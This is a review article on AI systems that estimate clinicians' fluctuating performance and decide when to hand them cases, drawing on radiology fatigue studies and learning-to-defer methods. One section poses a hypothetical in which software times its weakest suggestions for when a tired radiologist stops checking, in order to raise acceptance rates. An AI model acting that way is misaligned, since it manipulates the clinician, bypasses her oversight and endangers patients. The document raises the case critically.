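# AI systems that model and adapt to human performance: effects on reliance, oversight and responsibility

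## What it means for an AI system to adapt to a person's performance

Some AI systems estimate how well the person working with them is likely to perform, and change their behaviour as that estimate changes. They may pass a decision to the person or keep it, reword a piece of advice, add an explanation or sound an alert. The idea goes back to research on automation in the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers have since applied it to medical images, among other things. It raises the technical question of whether adapting improves the joint result, as well as questions about whether people still check the machine's work and who is responsible for a mistake.

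A radiologist might have a hundred images to read in a shift. For each image, software estimates the chance that its own reading would be right and the chance that hers would be right at that hour. If her chance is at least as high, the software sends her the image. Otherwise the software's reading stands and she never sees the image. When a later test confirms or overturns one of her readings, the software updates its estimate of her accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) illustrates its method with nearly this case, a radiologist whose reliability falls over a working day, although the experts in its experiments are simulated. The method is a form of learning to defer, which means training a system to choose, case by case, whether it or a person should make the decision.

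The software's estimate of the radiologist is an example of a performance model, which gives the likelihood that a person will decide correctly, or respond in a particular way, at a given moment. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour in response to such a model without an instruction from the user.

### Variability between people and within one person

Human performance variability means differences in accuracy, speed or attention, both between people and in one person over time. People can differ widely even within one profession. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians read the same test images without AI, and their scores ranged from 0.711 to 0.874. The score is the chance that a reader rates a random image with a fracture as more suspicious than a random image without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Job titles are only a rough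 guide to such differences. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, consultants working unaided caught 68.5% of cancers, junior residents 56.9% and senior residents 55.4%. Both studies show how much performance varies, but neither tested an adaptive system, so they don't show whether adapting to that variability helps.

Fatigue is the familiar cause of change in a person's performance, but it doesn't have to produce a steady decline. Mou and colleagues point out that a radiologist may get worse through the morning and recover after lunch and a walk. A hospital could capture much of the variability between radiologists by testing each one once and giving each a fixed setting, but the software needs new observations throughout the day to track changes within one person.

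People also differ in how much they gain from AI, and a performance model can predict this gain too. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which uses data from 140 radiologists and 324 patient cases, defines the gain as a radiologist's error without AI minus the error with it. Predicting the gain would help a system choose when to offer advice, as well as who should read the image.

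### Who changes the setting

The radiologist could adjust the software herself, setting it to keep all routine images after three o'clock, or to send her everything on days when she feels fresh. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) distinguishes adaptable automation, where the human operator sets the level of automation, from adaptive automation, where the system sets it.

The committee saw advantages in both adaptable automation, which the operator adjusts, and adaptive automation, which adjusts itself. An operator who makes the change herself can anticipate and prepare for it, and the few studies that compare the two approaches generally favour adaptable automation on workload, task performance and user preference. But operators can become too busy to change the settings, and changing them adds to their work. A tired radiologist may also misjudge how tired she is, which is perhaps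 the best reason for letting software make the change.

An AI system can be adaptive without rewriting its own software. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, notes that a fixed rule can produce changing assignments because it takes current circumstances as an input. For example, a hospital could approve one rule and freeze it, and the radiologist might still get sixty images on Monday and forty on Tuesday.

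Not every system that allocates work adapts to the worker. Heydari describes the MASAI mammography trial, in which AI helped determine whether each examination got one reading by a radiologist or two. In this trial of real screening, screen-reading workload fell by 44.3% with a similar cancer detection rate. As Heydari describes it, the allocation was based on the examination and used no estimate of the individual radiologist's performance.

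### The loop

Adaptation is a loop of four steps. The system first measures something about the person, such as whether her recent image readings were correct, how long she took or where she looked. It uses this to predict how she will do on the next case. Depending on the prediction, it sends her the image, handles the image itself, or changes what it shows her. Her response then changes what the system will measure next time.

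It is the last step that makes the problem hard. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, put it into their model as a running count of workload, ρ:

ρₜ₊₁ = ρₜ + 1 if the person takes case t, and ρₜ₊₁ = ρₜ if the machine takes it.

The simulated expert's accuracy depends on ρ. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls towards a floor. After the warm-up, every image the software sends makes the expert slightly less accurate on later images, so a good policy has to save the expert's attention for the cases that need it. Zhang and colleagues assume that only the expert's own cases cause fatigue and that recovery waits until the next session, but a real radiologist may get bored or rest during a quiet hour.

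The system's decisions also affect the data it collects about the expert. Mou and colleagues point out that a system in use can observe whether the expert is correct only on the cases it sends them. When the machine keeps a case, their method carries the last observed value forward. Suppose the radiologist misreads an image just before lunch, and a cruder rule than theirs stops sending her work because of that one error. With no new readings from her, the system's estimate would stay low even when her performance recovered after lunch.

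Over months the response goes beyond fatigue. Heydari writes the general relation as

Xₜ₊₁ = F(Xₜ, Iₜ, εₜ₊₁),

where X is the state of the people, the machine, the task and the habits between them, I is the current arrangement of the work, and ε is chance. A manager can change I in an afternoon, but X moves at its own pace. If the software has kept all the easy fractures for a year, handing them back to the radiologist does not at once restore her skill at reading them.

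Few researchers have studied the whole loop. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that only 10 modelled uncertainty about the human side and only 11 observed people beyond a single episode. They found that researchers mostly build the sensing on its own and judge it by how accurate its estimates are, without asking whether acting on those estimates helps. They chose the works to cover the range of mechanisms rather than to count the literature, so the proportions are only indicative.

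### Two senses of "exploiting" variability

Exploiting variability means acting on predicted differences in human performance. The phrase has an innocent sense and a less innocent one.

In the first, the aim is a better joint result. Suppose the radiologist gets 92% of the first fifty images right and 84% of the last fifty, while the software gets 88% right throughout. Either of them alone would get 88 of the hundred right. If she takes the first fifty and the software takes the rest, they get 46 plus 44, or 90. The gain of two images comes entirely from timing, and it depends on correctly predicting that her accuracy will fall. If she has recovered by the afternoon and would again get 92% right, she would score 92 alone, and the switch would lose two images.

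In the second sense, the system adapts to get a response that the person would not give on reflection. In a hypothetical case, the same software detects that after about the eightieth image, the radiologist tends to accept suggestions without opening the patient's earlier scans. A vendor whose contract rewards a high acceptance rate could have the software hold back its weakest suggestions until that point. This would need no new technology, since the measurements and the performance model could stay the same and only the objective would differ.

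One test is whether the radiologist would approve of the arrangement if someone explained it to her. Most radiologists could accept giving up some images late in the day if the figures were sound, but few would accept a system that waits for them to stop checking. Software that saves its *correct* suggestions for the hour when she is most compliant falls awkwardly in between, because it could raise accuracy but would do so by bypassing her judgement. That is exploitation in both senses, and a hospital that looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem.

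### Origins in adaptive automation and Army research

The National Academies committee traces adaptive automation to work by Rouse in 1988. It was meant to return periods of manual work to automated tasks, so that operators stayed engaged and kept their skills. By 1996 Scerbo had listed several possible triggers for switching between manual and automated work: a set time, a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance, a physiological measure, or a model of the operator. Experiments with people found lower workload and better engagement during the manual periods, and some found better retention of skill. In the radiology example, the software uses the same mechanism to take work from the person when her performance flags. Her skill depends a good deal on whether an adaptive system hands work back or takes it away.

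In the 2010s, the US Army Research Laboratory began studying human variability as a subject in its own right, objecting that engineers had treated it as a nuisance. In a project description published by its partner, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the laboratory criticised "inflexible systems designed to mitigate against human variability", with interfaces simple enough for operators performing below average. It argued that if software could predict when a person would perform well or badly, it could adapt and get more out of that person. DeCostanza, Marathe and colleagues (2018), in *Individualized, Adaptive Technologies for Teamwork*, expected such technology to let people vary more in what they do while keeping the whole system's results consistent.

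Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, described how this might work. They wrote that designers must "account for and exploit this variability", meaning exploit in the first sense, for the joint result. They measured performance over several time scales, looked for behavioural and physiological signs that accompanied changes in it, and used those signs to compute a confidence score for the person's decisions. Decisions from low-confidence periods then counted for less in the joint decision, as readings from a noisy sensor would. In one test task, people had to spot targets in images shown at two to ten per second.

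*The Privileged Sensing Framework (2018)* proposes to "privilege" information from a human or a machine according to the characteristics of each, the task and the goals. In a 2017 press release from ARL Public Affairs, *Army Study Reveals New Findings on Human-Autonomy Interaction*, Marathe described the person as "a special class of sensor", and no longer the one whose command is always final. Yet according to the same release, the framework preserves the human as a primary and central authority. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a person does not have the final say when the system can discount her decision for a low confidence score.

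The published evidence for the framework came from simulations, though Marathe reported further studies in driving and target detection. He estimated that a general version was about twenty years away. Outside reviewers, in the National Academies' *2015-2016 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (2017), considered the work on variability exceptional and agreed that current systems suit "the average performance of the average person". They were less satisfied with the laboratory's focus, which was almost entirely on brain and body signals rather than ordinary behavioural and psychological measures, and they wanted the work to aim at a well-defined set of tasks. They also found that too many studies across the laboratory's human sciences used its own researchers as subjects.

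### Reliance, oversight and responsibility

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. A radiologist over-relies if she signs off an image that the software marked as clear when it shows a tumour. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right, as when she dismisses a fracture that the software correctly marked. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. A radiologist can have this tendency without making an over-reliance error, for example if she checks nothing all morning but the software is right every time.

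All of these terms apply only if she receives the software's output. When the software keeps an image instead of passing it to her, she has nothing to accept or reject, and the hospital is the one relying on the software.

Human oversight means that a person monitors a system and can detect its errors and correct or stop them. A radiologist who sees every automated reading but cannot change any, or who can stop the software but cannot see what it has kept, is not overseeing it. Reliable software can make oversight harder. The National Academies committee reports that people who monitor more reliable automation are less likely to be aware of what they need to know when they have to take over.

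Responsibility has four senses, and a single case can show how they differ. Suppose that at four in the afternoon the software's estimate of the radiologist's performance has dropped, so it reads the seventy-first image itself instead of passing it to the radiologist, and it misses a tumour.

- **Assigned duty** is what her role requires of her. If the hospital's rules make her answerable for the day's whole list, the image was hers, although she never saw it.
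- **Causal responsibility** is how much her own contribution determined the outcome. Here it was close to nil. Had the software sent her the image along with a wrong suggestion, and had she accepted it, her share would have been larger.
- **Moral responsibility** is whether she deserves blame, which turns on what she knew and what she could have done. She might deserve some if she had noticed the software missing such tumours for weeks and told nobody.
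- **Legal liability** is who must pay compensation or face a penalty under the law that applies. That could be the radiologist, the hospital, the manufacturer or some combination of them, and a court need not follow the causal shares in deciding.

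## How systems measure and predict a person's performance

Software has to estimate how likely the radiologist is to read the next image correctly, because it can't measure this directly. It bases the estimate on her earlier work and on how her eyes and body behave, all of which can mislead.

### Signals from the work itself

Past correctness is the most direct evidence of a person's performance, but in cancer screening it is scarce and slow to arrive. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the records of 1,069,566 women screened in England. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of them, and symptoms revealed it in another 2,046 within three years, so a hospital may learn of a miss years after the reading. English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, which at these rates include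 about fifty cancers. An estimate of a reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers she catches) based on so few cases has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, which is far too wide to show whether she reads worse at four in the afternoon than at ten in the morning. Airports avoid a similar problem by adding simulated weapons to X-ray images of baggage, so that they know the right answer at once.

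Late or missing feedback did little harm in simulations by Mou and colleagues, at least when the simulated expert behaved as expected. On a task of classifying everyday photographs, withholding all feedback lowered joint accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, because the software had learned in training when the expert's performance tended to decline. Feedback was more useful when the expert departed from that pattern, but it added only 0.58 points in the example they highlight. Most of the benefit therefore depends on people following a pattern that appeared in the software's training.

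Response time is available immediately and easy to record, but it can rise or fall when performance changes. Yee's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* reports an experiment by Hanna and colleagues in which readers spent 45% more time on cases after working overnight, and their diagnoses got worse. The experiment was small, with five faculty members and seven residents who each completed two sessions. In the English screening data, by contrast, readers sped up from an average of 73.7 seconds per woman at the start of a session to 55.1 seconds by the 200th, with no detectable loss of sensitivity. A slow reading could mean that the radiologist is tired, that the image is hard or that she is being careful. To tell these apart, software would need at least a record of her usual time on similar images.

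Software can also ask people how confident they are, although this adds a step to every case. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six laboratory studies, including one in which readers looked for lung nodules in 100 CT scans. Among scans that did contain nodules, the share that readers marked with the highest confidence fell from 61% in the first 25 cases to 32% in the last 25. The scale recorded confidence only for nodules that readers reported and counted every negative reading as zero, which limits its use as a warning sign. A reader who hesitated over a shadow and then dismissed it received the same score as one who saw nothing, although a monitoring system would need to distinguish between them.

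### Gaze, heart and brain

An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long, to within a fraction of a second. In radiology, these recordings can distinguish two kinds of error that lead to a missed tumour. *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026) defines a search error as one in which the radiologist's eyes never land on the tumour, or pass over it too briefly for her to notice it. In a decision error, she looks at the tumour for some time and judges it benign. An adaptive system could fix a search error by pointing to the region she had not examined, but pointing would do little for a radiologist who had already looked at the tumour and judged it benign.

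Gaze changes with fatigue. Krupinski and colleagues tracked the eyes of readers looking for bone fractures, and *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that the readers took longer to first look at a fracture late in the day, whether or not they went on to report it. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites work by Pershin and colleagues in which radiologists covered images less systematically as mental fatigue built up. In-car cameras rely on the same kind of signal. The main weakness of gaze data is that people can look at something without recognising it, so a normal scan path can end in a wrong diagnosis.

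Heart and brain signals are less directly related to the decision. A heart sensor measures pulse and the variation between beats, which respond to mental effort but also to caffeine, anxiety and climbing stairs. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity at the scalp and can show changes within seconds, but it also picks up signals from blinking and clenching the jaw. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, expect AI to detect overload, fatigue and stress from sensor networks and wearable devices. Even if a system can detect strain, it still has to predict whether the person will make an error, such as misreading the next image, and people under strain often perform well. The law may also limit what data an employer can collect.

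### How much performance varies

Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020) analysed mammogram readings by 197 radiologists who attended workshops. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that a reader correctly clears, was 82.74% in the early morning, 71.70% in the late morning and 81.39% by mid-afternoon. The researchers found no evidence of a change in sensitivity. Mou and colleagues cite the morning drop in specificity as a reason to build software that tracks the expert, but fatigue that builds steadily through the day would not produce this pattern. The study is also a poor test of fatigue because it compared times of day retrospectively. The researchers adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but the radiologists who read at eleven may have differed in other ways from those who read at nine.

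Zhang and colleagues check their simulated experts against another figure from real behaviour, a fall in recall from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings, which they credit to a 1997 paper by Cowley and Gale. "Recall" means sensitivity in machine learning, but in breast screening it means calling a woman back for further tests, and a fall in that could be an improvement. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study by Cowley and Gale, possibly the same one, in which experienced readers went through 120 cases. Misses tended to rise over the session and false alarms tended to fall. About a third of the cases were malignant, some thirty times the rate in English screening, and the readers knew that it was a test. Zhang and colleagues applied this fall in recall to simulated experts classifying images of colon tissue, so their check involved no new human readings.

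Records from real screening show much smaller changes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) analysed 360 readers and found no detectable change in sensitivity as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women whom readers wanted to call back fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, studied 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway and did find a decline in sensitivity. After adjustment for time of day and weekday, it fell from 88.6% at the tenth case in a batch to 86.9% at the hundredth and 85.9% at the 150th. Specificity rose from 94.8% at the tenth case to 95.9% at the 150th.

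A fall in sensitivity alongside a rise in specificity may mean that readers have become more reluctant to call something cancer, without becoming any worse at seeing it. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of formulas:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, d′ measures how well a reader distinguishes cancer from its absence, and c measures how much evidence the reader needs before reporting it. For the Norwegian figures, d′ is 2.83 at the tenth case and 2.82 at the 150th, while c rises from 0.21 to 0.33. On this calculation, the readers' ability hardly changed, and almost all of the decline in sensitivity came from a stricter threshold. Backmann and colleagues left out cancers that both readers missed, so the true sensitivity was lower throughout.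 A performance model that tracked only sensitivity would classify these readers as tired and start reassigning their cases, when reminding them to be less strict might be enough.

Testing the same people twice gives better evidence about fatigue. In the fracture experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, 40 radiologists and residents read 60 bone examinations, once before any clinical work and once after a full day of it. The average score was 0.885 before work and 0.852 after, where 1 is perfect, according to AuntMinnie's *Long shifts may reduce radiologists' ability to focus*. This design can show how a working day affects a group of readers, but not when the decline began or how much of it was due to reading rather than the time of day.

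Performance appears to vary more between people than over a working day or session. The five clinicians in the hip-fracture study differed by 0.163 on the same scale, about five times the effect of a day's work, though on a different task. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) reports that seven readers at one screening centre called back between 3.6% and 5.9% of women over four years, a wider gap than the average change within a session in the English data. On these figures, software would predict performance better from a reader's identity than from how long she has been reading.

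The simulations assume much larger swings in performance. In the "rapid fatigue" test by Zhang and colleagues, the expert's accuracy drops from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. Mou and colleagues took the shape of the decline in their chest X-ray experiment from a study of real residents and amplified it to make the methods easier to tell apart. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but a hospital should expect smaller gains if its radiologists vary as little as the screening records suggest.

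### Automation that responds to measured workload

A few experiments have tested systems that measure real people and adapt to them as they work. Most measured workload, the mental effort a task demands of someone at the time. In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, Wilson and Russell (2007) trained neural networks to recognise high workload from the physiological signals of people operating simulated uninhabited aircraft. The system gave help when it detected high workload, and performance improved.

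Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, applied the idea to air traffic control. Twelve student controllers in Toulouse handled traffic scenarios in a realistic simulator, with and without automation that switched on when an EEG index of workload crossed a threshold. The automation came on mostly during the demanding periods, and the students' measured workload fell.

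Both experiments show that a system can act on physiological signals while someone works. Lower workload is limited evidence that the sensing helped, because help would probably reduce workload whenever it came. To test whether the sensing matters, researchers need to compare these systems with ones that give the same amount of help at moments unrelated to workload. They also need to measure errors, since a controller can feel less busy without making better decisions.

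Workload may be worth measuring. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who set their own pace. The screeners' detection of simulated threats showed little sign of declining over time when bags came at a low or medium rate, but it declined when the rate was high. The effect of time on performance may therefore depend on how hard a person is working, which a system that counts only cases or hours would miss.

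A fixed break is the simplest alternative to sensing, but the evidence for it in mammography is also thin. *Take a break* compared 21 readers who took a break while reading 40 three-dimensional mammograms with 24 who did not, and found no evidence of a difference in accuracy. Sensitivity in the group without a break fell from 100% in the first twenty cases to 90% in the second twenty, but with so few readers this could easily be chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

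### Averages, hard cases and outdated estimates

A model built on averages can be wrong about most of the people it covers. Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University reviewed 97,671 screening mammograms read by 18 radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls*, the odds of calling a woman back rose by 7% with each additional hour. But according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2022), the increase appeared among less experienced radiologists reading three-dimensional mammograms, with no evidence of it among those with more than five years' experience. Software that applied the 7% to everyone would rate experienced radiologists as less reliable late in the day without evidence that they were. The software of Zhang and colleagues could make the same kind of error because it doesn't fit a fatigue curve to each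 person, and they acknowledge that it may not capture individual differences in fatigue.

Averages from one task don't apply well to other tasks either. In the laboratory studies that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues re-analysed, sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points over 100 chest CT scans and by 8 over 100 chest X-rays, but rose by 15 over a session of 27 mammograms. The CT scans moved past at a fixed speed, so a tired reader could not slow down to compensate. Screening radiologists can slow down, which may be one reason fatigue affects their performance less.

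Systems that infer fatigue from errors can also mistake harder cases for a tired reader. In the fracture experiment, readers saw 30 easier examinations followed by 30 harder ones. Software that tracked only their errors would have attributed the change at the thirty-first case to fatigue. A similar problem arose unintentionally in Norway, where Backmann and colleagues found 7.2 correctly detected cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions of a batch and 3.8 after position 66. This was probably because staff sometimes told radiologists which images looked suspicious and the radiologists read those first. In the raw data, sensitivity fell from 93.2% to 83.7% between those two groups. Much of that gap disappears in the adjusted figures, which leave out the first three positions.

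In one arm of the original English trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, so the women at the end of one expert's session were at the start of the other's. Both experts became faster and called back fewer women as the session went on, so differences between the women can't explain the trend. A hospital could vary the order of cases in the same way before relying on a model that is supposed to detect fatigue.

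Even an accurate estimate goes out of date, for example when a radiologist gains experience or the hospital buys a new scanner. Breaks also complicate the estimate, because in England they only partly reset readers' behaviour. Experts called back about 5% of women at the start of the working day, and about 4.7% at the start of a session after a break of at least 20 minutes. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending an expert a case to check whether she has recovered, even though by the software's own estimate she is the worse choice for that case.

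### False alarms when impairment is rare

Suppose a detector warns when the radiologist is impaired. It has 90% sensitivity, so it catches nine in ten impaired moments, and 90% specificity, so it stays silent in nine of ten normal ones. She is impaired 5% of the time. Over 1,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Impaired | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not impaired | 95 | 855 | 950 |
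| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms, 95 (68%) are false, even though the detector is right 90% of the time overall. This is because normal moments, which can trigger false alarms, far outnumber the moments the detector is meant to catch. If the software takes an image away at every alarm, it will usually take it from someone who was fine. Specificity would have to rise to about 95% for half of the alarms to be correct.

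False alarms are a bigger problem for people on whom the sensors work less well. Optical heart-rate sensors shine light into the skin, so skin tone and tattoos can affect the reading. EEG electrodes need contact with the scalp, which is harder to get through thick or braided hair, and glasses can interfere with eye tracking. If specificity for one group were 80% instead of 90%, with everything else the same, 190 of 235 alarms would be false, or 81%. A hospital that checked only the average across its staff might never notice the difference.

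A correct alarm may also give the software little useful information. Suppose the radiologist reads 88% of images correctly when she is alert and 85% when she is impaired, a drop about as large as the one Krupinski and colleagues measured on their scale. Only about a third of alarms are real, so her expected accuracy after an alarm is 87%, less than one percentage point below her usual average. If the software gets 86% right, it should still send her the image.

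## Handing decisions to the person or the machine by predicted accuracy

If an alarm leaves the radiologist's expected accuracy at 87% and the software's is 86%, she is still the better choice for the image. Learning to defer applies this comparison to every case, sending each one to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right. The rule is hard to apply because the software has to estimate both chances, and its decisions to hand over or keep cases can change the person's chance of being right.

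### The basic rule

For an image x, let α(x) be the chance that the radiologist would read it correctly and m(x) the chance that the software's most likely answer is correct. The software hands over the image when

α(x) ≥ m(x).

Even a machine that is more accurate overall should hand over the individual images on which the person is more likely to be right. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of telling whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. In the recorded answers, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the software on 97.2%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had given it would have reached 99.4%, so no handover rule could have gained more than 2.2 percentage points over the software alone. Their system handed over about 1% of images,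 so its coverage, the share of cases the machine decides without the person, was 99%. They estimated that it would cut the human work on a month's images from 302 hours to about three.

Researchers studied classifiers that can decline to answer long before they studied handovers, and Mou and colleagues trace the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow. Such a classifier declines when its confidence is low, regardless of who gets the case next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the original form of learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). They showed that a system can be more accurate and fairer if it also considers the strengths and biases of the person who will receive the case.

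Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved a problem with training such systems. A neural network learns through small adjustments that lower an error score, but a count of wrong decisions changes in jumps, so it doesn't show which adjustments would help. Mozannar and Sontag treated "hand over" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses and found a smooth score whose best solution makes the same decisions as the rule. After ideal training, each diagnosis gets a weight equal to its probability divided by 1 + α, and handing over gets a weight of α divided by 1 + α.

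Suppose the software gives an image an 80% chance of showing a fracture, and the radiologist would be right 90% of the time. The weights are 0.42 for a fracture, 0.11 for no fracture and 0.47 for handing the image to the radiologist. Handing it over correctly has the largest weight, because the radiologist is more likely to be right than the software.

The rule works only if the predicted probabilities match actual accuracy. Software that reports 95% confidence on images where it is right 80% of the time will keep images that the radiologist should read. The rule also counts every error equally, so a hospital that considers a missed tumour worse than a false alarm would have to weight the two errors differently. Training is difficult too, because it requires the person's answer to every training image. Mou and colleagues found no such record over time for any of their three tasks, so they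 simulated their experts.

### Adding time to the rule

When the person's accuracy changes, α(x) becomes αₜ(x), her chance of being right on image x at time t. The software does not tire, so its side of the comparison stays the same. Mou and colleagues point out that tracking time helps only if the person's accuracy crosses the machine's. A radiologist whose accuracy falls from 96% to 90% over a day should still get an image on which the software's confidence is 85%, so modeling her fatigue would not change who gets the image.

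Zhang and colleagues named their method FALCON. It represents the person's accuracy as a function of ρ, the number of cases she has taken in the session. The first curve that they publish starts at 0.9 and rises to a peak of 1 after five cases out of 100. After this warm-up it follows the formula

w(ρ) = 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + exp[0.1(ρ − 37.5)]).

Predicted accuracy falls toward a floor of 0.7 as the person handles more cases. The midpoint of the decline is at 37.5 cases, and a parameter of 0.1 sets its steepness. Predicted accuracy is about 0.96 after the person has handled 20 cases and 0.73 after 60.

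Suppose the machine's confidence is 85% on every image. The person's predicted accuracy is 85.4% on her 37th case and would be 84.6% on her 38th, so under the case-by-case rule the machine stops handing her images after the 37th. In this model she recovers only between sessions, so her predicted accuracy stays just below 85% and she gets none of the remaining images.

### Planning ahead

The case-by-case rule ignores how judging one case affects the person's accuracy on later ones. Suppose she has the same fatigue curve as before, and her accuracy depends only on how many images she has already judged. The machine is right on 90% of the first fifty images and 75% of the last fifty, which are harder for it. Under the rule, she takes 30 of the first fifty, because she is slightly more accurate than the machine while she is fresh. She then takes 23 of the last fifty before her accuracy falls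 below 75%.

The expected result is 85.7 correct decisions out of 100. A better plan leaves all the early images to the machine and gives her all the later ones, which raises the expected result to 90.2. In the first plan, her early readings added about 1.6 correct decisions over the machine but led to about 6.1 fewer later. The machine alone would get 82.5 right and the person alone about 81.

A planning system should therefore hand over a case only when the immediate gain covers the later cost:

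w − m ≥ V(ρ) − V(ρ + 1).

Here w is the person's accuracy on this case, m is the machine's, and V(ρ) is the expected number of correct decisions on the remaining cases if she has taken ρ so far. The right-hand side is usually positive, because another case tires her. It can be negative during the warm-up, when giving her an easy case may be worthwhile because it brings her closer to her peak.

The plan in this example relies on knowing that the hard images come last. In a hospital, the order would rarely be known in advance, and FALCON trains on images in random order. FALCON can still learn how often hard cases appear and reserve some of the person's capacity for them, but its advantage over the case-by-case rule would be smaller than in the example.

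### How the two 2026 methods work

FALCON learns its policy by trial and error in simulated sessions. For each session, the training program draws 100 or 200 images and a random set of values for the fatigue curve. A neural network receives the current image, the person's count and a memory of the session so far, then chooses whether the person or the machine decides. Each correct decision by either earns a point, and the network gradually changes its choices to earn more points over whole sessions. Because the fatigue curves vary, the policy is a compromise across many possible people.

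Training also keeps the share of cases handed to the person between a lower and an upper limit. If the network hands over too many, the program raises a penalty on each handover, and if it hands over too few, a second penalty pushes it to hand over more. To leave about 40% of cases to the machine (its coverage), Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65%. These limits apply to the average over sessions, so they do not guarantee anyone a particular workload on a given day.

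Mou and colleagues' method, EDA-L2D, uses the person's recent results instead of a fatigue formula. Its network extracts features from the image and combines them with a record of whether the person's last checked answer was correct. A recurrent component, which carries information from one case to the next, uses this input to update a summary of the session. The network then scores each possible answer and the option of handing the case to the person, and it hands the case over if that option scores at least as high as every answer. During training, the network receives the person's result on every case, but in use it receives only some of them.

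Mou and colleagues also built a simpler version without the recurrent component. It has a separate handover score for each position in the sequence, so it can learn that a particular expert tends to do badly around the fortieth image, but it cannot adjust if she has an unusually good day.

The two methods make different assumptions about what causes fatigue. FALCON's simulated person tires only by taking cases, so the software can keep her fresh by leaving her idle. In Mou and colleagues' simulations, the person's accuracy depends on the position in the sequence and declines at the same rate whether she or the machine does the work. Resting her would therefore not preserve her accuracy, and planning ahead would gain nothing. A radiologist's fatigue probably depends both on how much she has read and on how long she has been at work, and neither simulation combines the two.

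### Results with simulated experts

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods, including those of Madras and colleagues and of Mozannar and Sontag. The other two can adjust to an unfamiliar expert from a few sample answers, but all four assume that an expert's accuracy stays constant. Mou and colleagues compared EDA-L2D with a standard learning-to-defer system that does not account for time. For FALCON, the table gives the best result among the four competing methods, and for EDA-L2D, it gives the results of the recurrent version. FALCON's score is accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

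| Method | Test | Measure | Comparison | New method |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| FALCON | Photographs in 100 categories | Average accuracy, % | 71.01 | 74.01 |
| FALCON | Colon tissue | Average accuracy, % | 83.24 | 84.13 |
| FALCON | Emotions in photographs | Average accuracy, % | 63.26 | 64.40 |
| FALCON | Microscope images of collagen | Average accuracy, % | 84.61 | 86.08 |
| EDA-L2D | Photographs, annotator 454 | Accuracy, % | 90.38 | 93.70 |
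| EDA-L2D | Photographs, annotator 1004 | Accuracy, % | 91.51 | 93.66 |
| EDA-L2D | Photographs, annotator 54 | Accuracy, % | 93.93 | 94.84 |
| EDA-L2D | Chest X-rays, general residents | Area under curve | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| EDA-L2D | Chest X-rays, emergency department | Area under curve | 0.774 | 0.806 |

On a third task, detecting hate speech in tweets, EDA-L2D gained between 0.88 and 1.35 percentage points with three invented patterns of change.

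FALCON's advantage grew as the simulated expert tired faster. On the 100-category photographs, with every method trained on the fatigue pattern it was tested on, FALCON beat the best competitor by 0.8 points with a steady expert, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. The steady expert stayed above 80% accuracy and the machine reached only 65%, so the expert was always more accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that in this case sharing the work was no better than leaving it all to one of them. They found that the normal fatigue pattern closely matched the published fall in radiologists' recall over 100 mammogram readings, although English and Norwegian screening records show much smaller changes in sensitivity.

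The test also favored FALCON, because the fatigue curves in training and testing came from the same formula. FALCON's success with new curves shows that it can handle different values in that formula, but not that it could handle a person who tires in some other way.

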